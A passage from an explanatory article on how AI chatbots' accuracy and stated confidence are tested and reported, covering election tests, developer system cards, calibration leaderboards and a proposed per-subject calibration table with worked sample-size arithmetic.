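Poor access to data can also limit independent testing. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, about tests before German state elections in 2024, says this greatly restricted the group's work on chatbots other than Microsoft's Copilot. Chatbots may also answer different people differently. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports on a research team studying this, though the team says it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If the variation is large, users will need to check a public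 record against at least a few tests from their own accounts.

The election test has a more basic gap for users who want to weight stated confidence, because its questions were ordinary searches that didn't include a request for the chatbots' confidence. The results give a user who ignores confidence a much better estimate of accuracy, but they can't show whether Claude's wrong answers about voting came with lower confidence than its right ones.

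### What developers publish

The review of nine model families mentioned at the start found no calibration results in their technical reports and model cards. Some system cards, the long documents that accompany new models, include related information. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as part of what the company counts as honesty, but in practice the card reports how often the model was right, wrong or unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 indicates that the newer model abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

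A model's rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are a track record with two levels of confidence, answering and abstaining. Suppose an old model gets 60% of questions right and 15% wrong, and abstains on the other 25%. When it answers, it is right 80% of the time. A newer version gets 66% right and 24% wrong, and abstains on 10%. Its answers are right only 73% of the time, so a user who can look things up elsewhere should trust each one less than before, even though a headline could correctly report higher accuracy.

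A model can have broad knowledge and still tend to guess. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but 15th on a measure of how often models admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer.

Neither kind of figure shows how often a model is right when it states 95% confidence. A single calibration error doesn't show this either, and Scale AI gives only that and accuracy for each model. In August 2025 the top model on its leaderboard had an accuracy of about 25% and a calibration error of 50%. A model that stated 75% every time and was right a quarter of the time would get those figures. So would a model that stated 100% on half its answers, of which half were right, and 50% on the rest, all of which were wrong. A user with the second model's track record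 would know to discard its 50% answers, but the first model's stated confidence would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

ConfidenceBench comes closer. For two of its fifteen models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues show what share of answers was right in each range of stated confidence, but they don't divide these results by subject. They also keep the questions private, which limits outsiders' ability to check individual answers. A tester could reduce that problem by publishing each set of questions after replacing it.

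A useful public table would give results for every subject and confidence level, with enough detail for users to judge how reliable each row is. The example below uses the earlier figures for geography and tax, as if a tester had asked the model 1,000 different questions in each subject.

| Subject | Stated confidence | Answers checked | Right | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 95% | 800 | 85% | 2 points |
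| Geography | 60% | 200 | 40% | 7 points |
| Tax | 95% | 650 | 52% | 4 points |
| Tax | 60% | 350 | 11% | 3 points |

The publisher should state the model version, product, tools, settings, language and dates above the table, along with the exact wording used to ask for confidence. It should explain how it chose the questions and who or what marked the answers, and count refusals and unreadable replies separately. The questions should resemble what people ask. A set chosen to make AI models fail will make any model look overconfident, and a developer shouldn't fill the table with easy questions either.

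Measuring accuracy for twenty combinations of subject and confidence level, with a margin of error of 5 points, would take about 3,900 checked answers. That isn't many by the standards of current testing; Dewey Digital collected 40 times as many answers for the election test. Marking the answers would take the most work, and the tester would have to repeat the process for each major version of the model.

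With such a table, users would need far fewer checks of their own. Someone with tax questions could start from the published finding that 52% of the tax answers given with "95%" confidence were right, give it the weight of 20 checks, and add their own results. If 9 of their first 10 such answers were right, their estimate would rise to about 65%. They would also have some reason to suspect that their questions were easier than the tester's.
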